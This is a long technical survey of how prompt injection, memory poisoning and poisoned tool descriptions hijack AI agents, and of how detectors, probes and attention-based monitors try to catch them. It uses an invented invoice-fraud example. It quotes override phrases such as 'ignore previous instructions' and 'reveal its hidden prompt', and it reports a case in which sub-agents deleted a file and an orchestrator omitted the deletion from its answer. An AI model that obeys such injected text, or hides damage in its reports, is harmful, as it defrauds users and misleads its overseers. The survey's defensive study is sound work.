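# Adaptive anomaly detection and continuous context auditing as defences for AI agents

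## What an agent reads, how it is attacked and what a monitor can see

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, calls a software tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it has finished the task. Companies let agents sort email, book travel, edit code and move money. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, and anyone who can add text to that material can try to redirect the agent. Two related defences are designed to detect such attempts. Anomaly detection compares an agent's behaviour with a description of what is normal for it and raises an alarm when the two diverge. Context auditing checks where each piece of text that reached the model came from, how it changed along the way and what it influenced.

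### The loop and the code around it

The example throughout is an invented purchasing agent. Each week an employee asks it to deal with the incoming invoices. It reads the supplier emails, looks up the matching orders, requests payments and keeps notes for the next session. One week an email that seems to come from a regular packaging supplier contains an extra paragraph. In it, the sender claims that the supplier has changed banks and asks the agent to replace the account number on file and pay all open invoices to the new account, which belongs to a thief.

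The model itself only produces text, and ordinary code does everything else. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call this code the harness. It runs the tool calls that the model writes, formats the results, assembles the next prompt, shortens the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes memory. They sort what an agent reads and writes into four stores:

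- the working context, which is the text the model receives at a given step;
- the session history, a full transcript of one run (one execution of the agent on one task) that the harness keeps outside the prompt;
- the environment, here the mailbox, the order database and the payment system;
- persistent memory, which lasts from one run to the next.

The model's only input is the working context. An email or an old note can influence it only after the harness has moved that text into the context, so the harness can keep a record at each transfer, which Shah and Kathrotia call an audit point.

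A harness may also pass a task and some of the stored state to a sub-agent with its own context. The purchasing agent could hand forty emails to a sub-agent and get back a one-page summary. It would then read about the new bank account in the sub-agent's paraphrase, which might leave out the sender's address.

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists six surfaces through which outside text enters an agent's loop: retrieved documents, tool results, memory records, installed skills (reusable instructions for a type of task), tool descriptions and messages from other agents.

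### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Well-built conventional software keeps its program separate from its input, but a language model does not. As *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, the system's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email all become one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, which the same layers process. Developers mark the parts with role tags such as "user" or "tool" and train the model to rank a user's wishes above anything in a tool result. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful engineering practice, but holds that they do not create a hard security boundary.

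*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows that role tags can have little effect on which role a model assigns to text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. When the researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening, it scored the model's reasoning as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. The scores therefore depended on the style of the text rather than its tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured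 the most.

In another of their experiments, an agent had to summarise a web page that hid a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, which followed it in 26%. Adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

Those were OpenAI models from 2025, and newer models resist better. The Decoder, a news site, reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within fifteen attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. But a benchmark score cannot show why a model resists. The model may recognise that the text came from a web page, which would protect it however the attack was worded. Or it may have seen similar attacks in training,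 in which case an unfamiliar wording could still work. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on familiarity with known attacks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that if a model separates instructions from data only with some probability, an attacker can use an automatic optimiser to find inputs on which the separation fails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists that separation as an open research problem.

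Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a difficulty, because agents often have to act on what they read. Weng and colleagues give the example of the request "do what Alice asked in her email", which an agent cannot carry out if it treats the email purely as data. An email giving a supplier's new bank details may also be legitimate, since suppliers sometimes change banks.

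### The attacks a monitor has to catch

The paragraph about the new account is an indirect prompt injection, an attacker's instruction hidden in content that the agent reads while doing a task for someone else. The crude form tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Weng and colleagues study a subtler form, in which the attacker fits the text to the task. For example, an electricity bill carries a note asking the payer to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. Some attacks need no instruction. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, showed at the 2024 Black Hat security conference that an email could present the attacker's bank details as a trusted company's. An employee who asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant for that company's details could then receive the false ones, presented as reliable (Lazzaro, 2024, *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized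 as an ‘automated phishing machine’*).

Evidence from the open web is patchier than evidence from laboratories. Google scanned an archive of public web pages and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most of the injections were unsophisticated, and the archive leaves out the major social media sites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

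Memory poisoning lets such an attack last beyond one session. If the purchasing agent ends its session by saving a note that the packaging supplier has a new account, the thief doesn't need to write again. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that an ordinary injection has to be in the context every time it acts, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. In their tests on two agent systems, the attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted malicious text once, in a single tool result, then followed five memory systems through later sessions and found all five vulnerable. In their example, which is similar to the purchasing case, an email misstates a user's preference, and the agent stores the false preference and forwards all later invoices to the attacker.

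Attackers can also plant instructions in tool descriptions. Before an agent can use a tool, the harness loads a short text, written by the tool's supplier, that explains what the tool does. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases built around 45 real tool servers. In one pattern, the description of an unrelated tool includes a rule that all outgoing email must go to a different address "for secure routing". The agent follows the rule while using a legitimate tool and never runs the poisoned one, so a log of tool calls contains only approved tools. The average attack success rate was 36.5% across 20 model settings, all from 2025 or earlier. Payloads written for tool results, which lacked a condition saying when to act, almost never worked when pasted into tool descriptions.

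A compromised agent can also compromise others. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes response poisoning, in which a compromised agent's output contains instructions for the agent that receives it. It cites a 2024 demonstration by Lee and Tiwari in which such instructions copied themselves to every agent the first one communicated with. *When Child Inherits* (2026) models sub-agents that start with a copy of contaminated memory and may then deviate too. The final answer may give no sign of an attack, as in a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026). A user asked for a summary of a web page about Python. The page contained an instruction to delete a file, and the sub-agent that fetched it deleted the file. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, confirmed the page's contents and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator, the agent in charge, accepted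 both reports and did not mention the missing file in its final answer.

These are mainstream concerns. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), an industry risk list, includes goal hijacking, memory and context poisoning, supply-chain weaknesses and insecure communication between agents, and links several of them to named incidents.

### What a monitor compares, and when

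Signature detection looks for attacks someone has already described, using known phrases, blocklisted account numbers, or rules such as a ban on agents emailing password files. It takes little computation, and its verdicts are easy to explain. But it misses attacks that its list doesn't cover, a limit that *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) notes for every check built on predefined rules.

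Anomaly detection measures how far a new case departs from a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour. *LLM4Log* (2026) sets out the common procedure for ordinary software logs, in which a program cuts the log into sessions or time windows, converts each into a form it can compare, and computes an anomaly score. *TraceAegis* (2025) applies the idea to an agent's sequence of tool calls and looks for calls in the wrong order and calls that make no sense together. If the purchasing agent has always looked up an order before requesting payment, a payment without a lookup stands out, even if nobody has catalogued that attack. Because anomaly detection reacts to anything unusual, it can catch new attacks, but it also raises false alarms about legitimate events, such as an honest supplier changing bank for the first time in six years.

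A company that reviews a tool's description only once, on installation, has no protection against what *MCPXKIT* (2025) calls a rug pull, where the supplier changes the description after users have come to trust the tool. A continuous check looks for changes to the description every time the harness loads it. Behavioural baselines need similar upkeep, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that current agent frameworks do not keep them between sessions, so anyone who wants one has to build the storage for it.

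A monitor may also act before or after the damage. One that sits inside the agent's loop holds a proposed payment while deciding whether to release or block it, which causes delay and stops some legitimate work. A monitor that reads the finished trace, the recorded steps of a run, cannot recall the money, but it needs no control over the agent and can see the whole run, including the harmless opening, the email and the later steps that served the thief.

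Both defences and attackers can be adaptive. An adaptive defence updates its baselines and rules as the agent's work changes and new attacks appear. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team argues for constant revision because injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". An adaptive attacker watches how the defended system responds and adjusts the attack. Anthropic has tested its browser agent against an automated adaptive attacker that combines techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each environment.

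### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector reads 5,050 runs of the purchasing agent, and that the agent was hijacked in 50 of them, meaning it acted on an injected instruction. These figures are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless runs | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm, here 100 of 5,000, or 2%. Although this rate is low, 100 of the 145 alarms are false because harmless runs are much more common than attacks.

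Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless runs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run, with ties counting half. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that would produce more alarms than operators could handle, a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a threshold that keeps alarms manageable.

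All these numbers depend on what counts as an attack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success. If the purchasing agent reads the thief's paragraph and ignores it, an alarm is correct for a detector of injected text but a false positive for a detector of hijacked runs. Attack success rate, by contrast, is the share of attempted attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and it can fall because the model improved while the monitor stayed the same.

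### Four places to notice the false account

A monitor could catch the thief's instruction in the email before the agent reads it and before any harm is done. But the monitor would have little evidence, since a fake but polite notice about a new bank account reads much like a real one.

A monitor could look at the model's internal state while the model processes the email. Ye and colleagues found that, before the model produced any tokens, their probe's measure of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. This requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet does not have.

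Anyone who logs tool calls can see the agent's actions. In this case the log shows the change to the supplier's record and the payment request in order, next to the task the employee set. The log alone may not be enough, because the text of a step cannot show whether a recipient is a stranger. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) therefore also gives its detector the user's contacts.

The last place is the stored note. A month later, the email is no longer in the context, and the note records only that the packaging supplier has a new account. The next payment matches the agent's own records, so it looks normal unless the harness also stored the note's source.

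## Screening content before the agent acts on it

A harness can run each email, web page or tool result through a detector before the agent acts on it. If the detector flags the text, the harness can discard it, cut out the suspicious passage, or stop and ask a person. Some detectors read only the text, so a company can put one in front of any agent. Others read a model's internal state while it processes the text.

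### Classifiers that react to single words

The fastest detectors are small language models trained to classify text as harmless or as an injection. They label a passage in about 15 milliseconds. ProtectAI and Meta have each published one.

Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that these classifiers often react to individual words. ProtectAI's classifier flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", apparently because so many attacks contain the word "ignore". Li and Liu built a test set of 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three words typical of attacks. ProtectAI's classifier labelled 57% of them correctly, and Meta's Prompt Guard labelled fewer than 1% correctly.

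To reduce this bias in their own classifier, later renamed PIGuard, Li and Liu first trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. They then ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so every token it flagged revealed a bias. Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, added them to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. Accuracy on the 339 sentences rose from 64% to 87%. On other test sets, PIGuard caught 77% of injections and wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary harmless texts. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, caught 79% and wrongly flagged 9%, but took almost eight seconds per text.

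PIGuard does worse on long documents. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested it in *AgentWatcher* while evaluating their own detector. When a model had to summarise government reports, simple injections succeeded 86% of the time with no defence and 80% with PIGuard. Li and Liu trained PIGuard on passages of at most 512 tokens, which may explain some of its weaker performance on long documents.

### A secret the detector has to repeat

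Known-answer detection uses a language model's weakness for injected instructions as the test. The detector gives a separate model a small task with a known answer, followed by the text it wants to check. The task might be "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text:", where the key is a random string of seven characters. If the key is missing from the model's reply, something in the text has probably distracted the model, and the detector reports an injection. Write g for the detection model, s for the instruction, k for the key and x for the text. The detector then flags x when

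k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

where ‖ means that one text follows the other.

A model that resists injections makes a poor detector of this kind, because it repeats the key whatever the text contains. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detection model to be easier to hijack. The training alternates between two steps. First, an optimiser searches for injections that hijack the agent's model while the detection model still repeats the key. The second step adjusts the detection model so that it fails to repeat the key on those injected texts but still repeats it on clean ones.

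Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarisation, with nine existing attacks and 35,700 injected texts. On average across the user's tasks, it missed at most 1% of injections for any attack and raised almost no false alarms.

Many of those texts were as short as a sentence or a text message, and the results did not carry over to agents. Wang and colleagues tried DataSentinel on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, email and travel. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 22% without a defence. On WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, the agent's score on harmless tasks fell from 99% to 42%, and on a test of finding a passage in a long document it fell from 100% to 8%. Scores fall like this when a detector mistakes clean text for attacks. DataSentinel may do so because its model, which is trained to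 be distractible, fails to repeat the key when the text is long.

Liu and colleagues report another weakness. If the attacker wants the same kind of task done as the user, but with a different result, the text may contain no rival instruction for the detection model to follow. One example is a spam message worded to get past a spam filter. The thief's email to the purchasing agent comes close to this case, because the thief and the employee both want the agent to pay invoices.

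### Judging text against written rules

AgentWatcher, the detector that Wang and colleagues built, runs after the agent proposes an action and looks for the text that led to it. Its inputs are the user's task, the outside text the agent has read so far, and the proposed action.

AgentWatcher first runs the agent's action and the text before it through an open model and records the attention weights, which measure how strongly each token of the action draws on each earlier token. It averages these weights across the whole model and all the tokens of the action. It then selects the three ten-token stretches with the highest averages and keeps each one with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. A second model, the monitor, receives these passages along with the task, the action and a list of rules. One rule defines an injection as text intended to take control away from the original task.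 Another exempts instructions that the agent needs to do the task. The monitor outputs a short explanation followed by "yes" or "no", and quotes the injected words if the answer is "yes".

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. PIGuard left the attack success rate at 6–8% in the same test. On WASP, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 31% to 2% without affecting performance on harmless tasks, whereas the agent scored 8% on those tasks with PIGuard.

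Most of the gain seems to come from the monitor's reasoning. When Wang and colleagues skipped the attention step and gave the monitor the whole context, attack success on AgentDojo stayed the same. The step made more difference on some long inputs, such as a code-completion test where it reduced the success of simple attacks from 10% to 3%. The reasoning is slow, at 8.2 seconds per check on a data-centre graphics processor, so Wang and colleagues suggest checking only risky actions.

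They also suggest letting users write their own rules, such as trusting any source the user names. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, then a request in that email would not count as an injection. This rule would be dangerous for the purchasing agent, because the employee told it to deal with the suppliers' emails and the thief's message appears to be one of them. The rule's safety depends on how well the harness checks who sent the email.

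### The same web page in four formats

Researchers wrote most of the injections in older test sets. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected real ones from web pages that a deployed browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of them built around these real injections. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector cannot score well by learning which topics or writing styles attackers prefer.

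Different browser agents read pages in different forms, so Chen and colleagues supply each page as HTML (its source code), Markdown (a simplified text version), an accessibility tree (the outline that a browser gives to screen readers) and a screenshot. They checked that the injection survived in every version.

The table shows how some of the detectors performed on the three text formats. The first number is the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct (100 is perfect). The number in brackets is the false-positive rate.

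| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 (1.4%) | 93.3 (7.4%) | 93.0 (5.8%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 (14.3%) | 91.3 (15.1%) | 91.6 (13.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 (21.0%) | 89.0 (21.2%) | 89.7 (19.1%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 (22.7%) | 90.1 (19.2%) | 90.7 (17.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 (4.0%) | 84.9 (3.8%) | 84.4 (4.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.1 (17.3%) | 70.4 (11.4%) | 76.3 (12.2%) |

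General-purpose models either flagged many clean pages or missed many attacks. The published figures imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks in HTML but flagged one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only one clean page in 25 but caught about 80% of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on 29,500 of the pairs, did better on both measures. It had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection as the test, and it was penalised during training whenever an attacked page failed to score clearly higher than its clean copy. Screening 1,000 pages with it costs about 18 cents, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

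The models caught different attacks depending on the format, even though the injected words were always there. In Markdown, the detection rate was about 14 to 16 points lower for attacks that posed as user preferences or tried to change the model's role, but only 4 points lower for attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 74% of attacks in its best format and 88% when an alarm in any of the three text formats counted, though combining formats this way also accumulates their false alarms. Screenshots were much harder for some models. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 78 on its best text format to 38 on screenshots, while a version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on images reached 93.

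The way Chen and colleagues chose the pages probably makes all these detectors look better than they are. They considered a page only if an existing classifier had flagged it or it matched a list of suspicious phrases. Three frontier models then voted twice each on whether the page contained an injection, and it was kept if at least four of the six votes were yes. The benchmark therefore barely tests detectors on injections that capable models fail to recognise, which may include the thief's notice.

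### Helpful instructions that look like attacks

A screen also has to let through the outside instructions that an agent needs. For example, a checkout page asks the customer to log in, and the shop then emails a code to enter. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life, each of which requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text. Li, Wen and colleagues combined these tasks with injected instructions to make 560 attack cases.

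With no defence, an agent running GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks when nobody attacked it. With ProtectAI's classifier screening its tool results, it completed none, and with PIGuard it completed 10%. Both classifiers cut attack success from 38% to below 2%, but an agent that can do very little is also less able to carry out an attacker's instructions. With Meta's newer classifier, Prompt Guard 2, the agent completed 60% of the tasks without an attack and 21% under attack, and 27% of the attacks still succeeded. When Prompt Guard 2 raises an alarm, the harness discards the whole tool result, including the facts the agent needed.

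PIGuard's extra training had reduced its bias towards words like "ignore", but that could not solve this problem, because a request to log in really is an instruction. Whether the agent should follow it depends on the user's task and on where the text came from, and a classifier given only the passage has neither piece of information. AgentWatcher's monitor is given the task. Wang and colleagues report that, on the same benchmark, the agent completed 48% of the tasks and no attack succeeded.

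The AgentDyn results overstate how much false alarms disrupt ordinary work. In Li and colleagues' tasks, the agent must always follow a helpful instruction to finish, so one false alarm can ruin the whole run. False alarms would do less harm to an agent that mostly summarises reports. The attacks all used one well-known template, so a low success rate is weak evidence that a defence would stop attacks worded differently.

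### What the model's activations and attention reveal

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them. These are the model's activations. If the activations for clean and injected prompts differ in a consistent way, a simple formula can tell the prompts apart. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products together and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

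score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at one token in one layer, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training fits w and b to labelled examples. The score is 0.88 when w · h + b is 2, and 0.12 when it is −2.

*PIShield* (2025) applies a linear probe to the last token of the prompt and by default raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.5. Probing the model's final layer did not give the best results, possibly because its activations are specialised for predicting the next word. The probe performed poorly at every layer of a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the probe depends on the model's own ability to recognise an instruction.

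Another way to detect an injected instruction is to measure the model's attention. Each layer of the model contains several attention heads, and each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that under attack some heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. To find these heads, they used 30 random sentences, with and without an added command to ignore the previous instruction, and measured each head's attention to the real instruction. They kept a head only if its average for clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, exceeded its average for attacked sentences plus four standard deviations. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads passed.

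Later studies compute the score for each selected head as a share:

focus = A(task) / (A(task) + A(outside text))

A(task) is the head's total attention on the user's task, measured from the last token of the prompt. The attack score is 1 minus the average focus of the selected heads. If a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the task and 0.10 to an email, its focus is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, and it contributes 0.25 to the attack score. If an injection changes the attention to 0.06 and 0.18, the focus falls to 0.25 and the contribution rises to 0.75. The model already computes these attention weights, so the method needs no extra model run.

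Hung and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.97 or higher on two sets of mostly simple prompts, and said that the same heads worked across datasets. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested this claim on agents. With the heads chosen in the original way, the average AUROC over five small models was again 0.97 on one of the original datasets, but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, which is close to guessing.

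Agents' tool results are long and structured, and on AgentDojo the focus scores of clean and attacked prompts largely overlapped. Kawasaki and Lee examined every head in one of the models. On the simple prompts, an injection lowered the focus of almost every head that helped identify attacks. On AgentDojo, 42% of the heads gave the user's task more of their attention when an injection was present, and Attention Tracker discards all such heads. A classifier that learned a positive or negative weight for every head reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 after training on the random sentences. Kawasaki and Lee had just 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results suggest that an operator needs training examples from agents like its own.

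### Five internal signals on the same attacks

Attention Tracker and PIShield may measure different things. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Sarthak Gupta and Priyanka Tembey tested both methods and three others on the same prompts.

The first of the other three was the role probe of Ye and colleagues, which uses the activations to identify the role the model assigns to a piece of text. Gupta and Tembey used it to measure how strongly outside text registered as part of the system's own instructions. The second was Dong and colleagues' exposure probe, a linear classifier trained on agent runs to predict whether the latest tool result contains an injection. It reads the activations just before the model starts its reply. The third was the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, an Anthropic method that translates activations into words the model is likely to output. Gupta and Tembey checked whether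 words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud" ranked high, and trained a classifier on the results. Their version also reads the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it can't prevent the model from starting one.

The experiments tested the methods on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, all laid out as a task followed by outside content. GPT-5.6-luna judged every reply twice, with a further judgement where the first two disagreed or were uncertain. An attack counted as successful only if the reply did what the attacker wanted. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. No detector was trained on these outcomes.

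The table shows each method's AUROC against the 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
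| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe were better at detecting successful attacks than failed ones, while the reverse was true of PIShield and the J-lens. On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost the same AUROC over all attacks, but on successful attacks PIShield scores 0.637 and Attention Tracker 0.949.

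An injection can be present without succeeding, partly because some of the clearest injections are also the easiest to refuse. One of the failed attacks on Qwen told the model to ignore all previous instructions, enter "unrestricted expert mode" and reveal its hidden prompt. A probe trained to detect injections should easily detect this one, but Qwen also refused it and summarised the document. One of the successful attacks was a support ticket about travel expenses with an "internal note" asking for administrator addresses. The note looked like part of the ticket, and Qwen supplied plausible addresses and passwords.

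To carry out an injected instruction, the model has to use information from the outside text when it composes its reply. Attention Tracker's attention score partly reflects that use, so it comes closer to measuring the harm.

Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that the successful attacks may also have differed from the rest in wording or length. They had strengthened some failed attacks by adding a sentence that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, and kept versions that then succeeded. These make up 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen but 234 of the 569 on Gemma, so the added sentence could explain some of the Gemma results. The Qwen results show the same pattern, even though far fewer of those attacks include the added sentence.

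Their results also help explain Attention Tracker's poor score on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee counted every injected prompt as an attack, whether or not the model obeyed it. If many of those attacks failed, the method would have looked weak even if it could recognise the successful ones. The long tool results probably lowered the score too, since Gupta and Tembey used single prompts with a clearly marked boundary between the task and the outside text.

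A probe can also be trained to predict whether attacks succeed. Gupta and Tembey cite a 2026 study called BASIS, in which a probe for the presence of an injection reached an AUROC of 1.000. The same probe's score reached only 0.707 when used to predict which attacks would succeed, while a probe trained on success averaged 0.953. Dong and colleagues got lower results for success on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, where probes for it reached 0.825–0.891 and probes for exposure reached 0.959–0.976.

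An operator can use both kinds of signal. A sign that an email contains an injection justifies quarantining it and alerts the company to an attempted attack. A sign that the injection is influencing the reply is a better reason to hold a payment.

### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

A model can identify an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify web pages, and separately had each model carry out a user's task on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the injection but followed it on 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%. Llama 3.1 8B missed the injection and followed it on 19% of pages.

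GPT-5.4 judged whether a model had followed the injection, and it probably counted some cases where the attacker gained little. In a separate test with simulated tools and files, the original injections achieved the attacker's goal in only 2% of Sonnet 5's tasks, but rewritten versions succeeded far more often.

The same gap can appear within a single run. Gupta and Tembey describe an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 steps where Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the exposure probe had detected it. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk, but its action did nothing to avoid it. In another 31%, it did not discuss the risk.

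A model's skill at spotting injections is therefore weak evidence that it will resist them as an agent, but a second copy of the model can still be useful as a screen. If each of the fifteen models had screened pages for itself and blocked the ones it flagged, it would have stopped about three quarters of the injections it went on to follow, but it would also have blocked many clean pages.

### Probes that learn the wrong thing

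A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples in its training data, which may have nothing to do with attacks. If the injected prompts are longer because someone added a paragraph to them, a probe can score well by measuring length. If the attacks come from one dataset and the harmless texts from another, it can learn to recognise the dataset.

Gupta and Tembey cite two studies that found such shortcuts. Fomin (2026) showed that probes on activations can rely on dataset identity, and that they do much worse on a dataset left out of training. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied agents that operate a computer from screenshots. They found that input length, text position or visual appearance could explain one probe's very high score, so the score was not evidence that the probe had detected malicious meaning.

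Kawasaki and Lee saw a similar failure. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of each of their five models. Its average AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.99 when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, but 0.58 when they came from different ones. Kawasaki and Lee suspect that activations carry too much detail about particular examples, such as keywords, and that a probe with thousands of weights can memorise it. Their attention-based classifier, which has a few hundred weights in one of the models, did better across datasets, with an AUROC of 0.79.

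Careful test design can rule out some shortcuts. Gupta and Tembey put their attacks and harmless prompts in the same layout so that a detector could not use formatting to tell them apart. The paired pages in BrowseSafe++ share a topic and source, but the attacked page is longer by the length of the injection. Adding harmless text of the same length to the clean page would remove this difference. The most direct check is to test on a dataset not used in training, and a company should want to see that result before trusting a probe on its own agent's traffic.

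### Who can use the internal methods

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can read the model's activations and attention weights, but usually only the developer can read those of a closed model. Hung and colleagues point out that a developer could show customers a summary such as the focus score without revealing anything else about the model.

A company that uses a closed model can still run an open model on the same text. AgentWatcher does this, and using the open model's attention weights, it cut attack success to about 1% or less for agents running GPT, Claude and Gemini models. An open model might also detect an injection in an email, but its activations show its own response to the email and may be a poor guide to whether the email has influenced the closed model.

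Even with access to the model's weights, running Attention Tracker can take much more memory. It reads from a table of attention weights that fast implementations of attention never store in full. Kawasaki and Lee found that using a slower implementation that stores the whole table raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. Their linear probe needed 2.2 gigabytes. The table grows with the square of the input's length, but Attention Tracker needs only the row for the last token, so a purpose-built implementation could avoid most of the extra memory use.

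## Detecting a hijacked run from its sequence of actions

Any operator, even one that rents a closed model, can collect an agent's tool calls as evidence. But a hijacked agent mostly uses its tools in ordinary ways. The purchasing agent reads suppliers' emails every week, sometimes corrects a supplier's record, and often requests payments. In the hijacked run it did all three, and a monitor that checked each call on its own would be unlikely to flag any of them. The order of the calls reveals the attack. The agent read an email from outside, replaced an account number with the one in the email, and then sent money to the new account.

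*A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu et al., 2026) simulated attacks of this kind. In one, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails someone outside the company. In another, it fetches some harmless material first. A classifier that saw only the current prompt and any attached outside text stopped 15% of the attacks, while a similar classifier that saw the last three turns stopped 77%.

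Some sequence detectors learn from normal runs and flag departures from them. Others learn from runs in which someone has marked the attacks.

### Learning the usual order of tool calls

The detector in *TraceAegis* needs only the order of the tool calls and each call's inputs and outputs. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record these, so the operator doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

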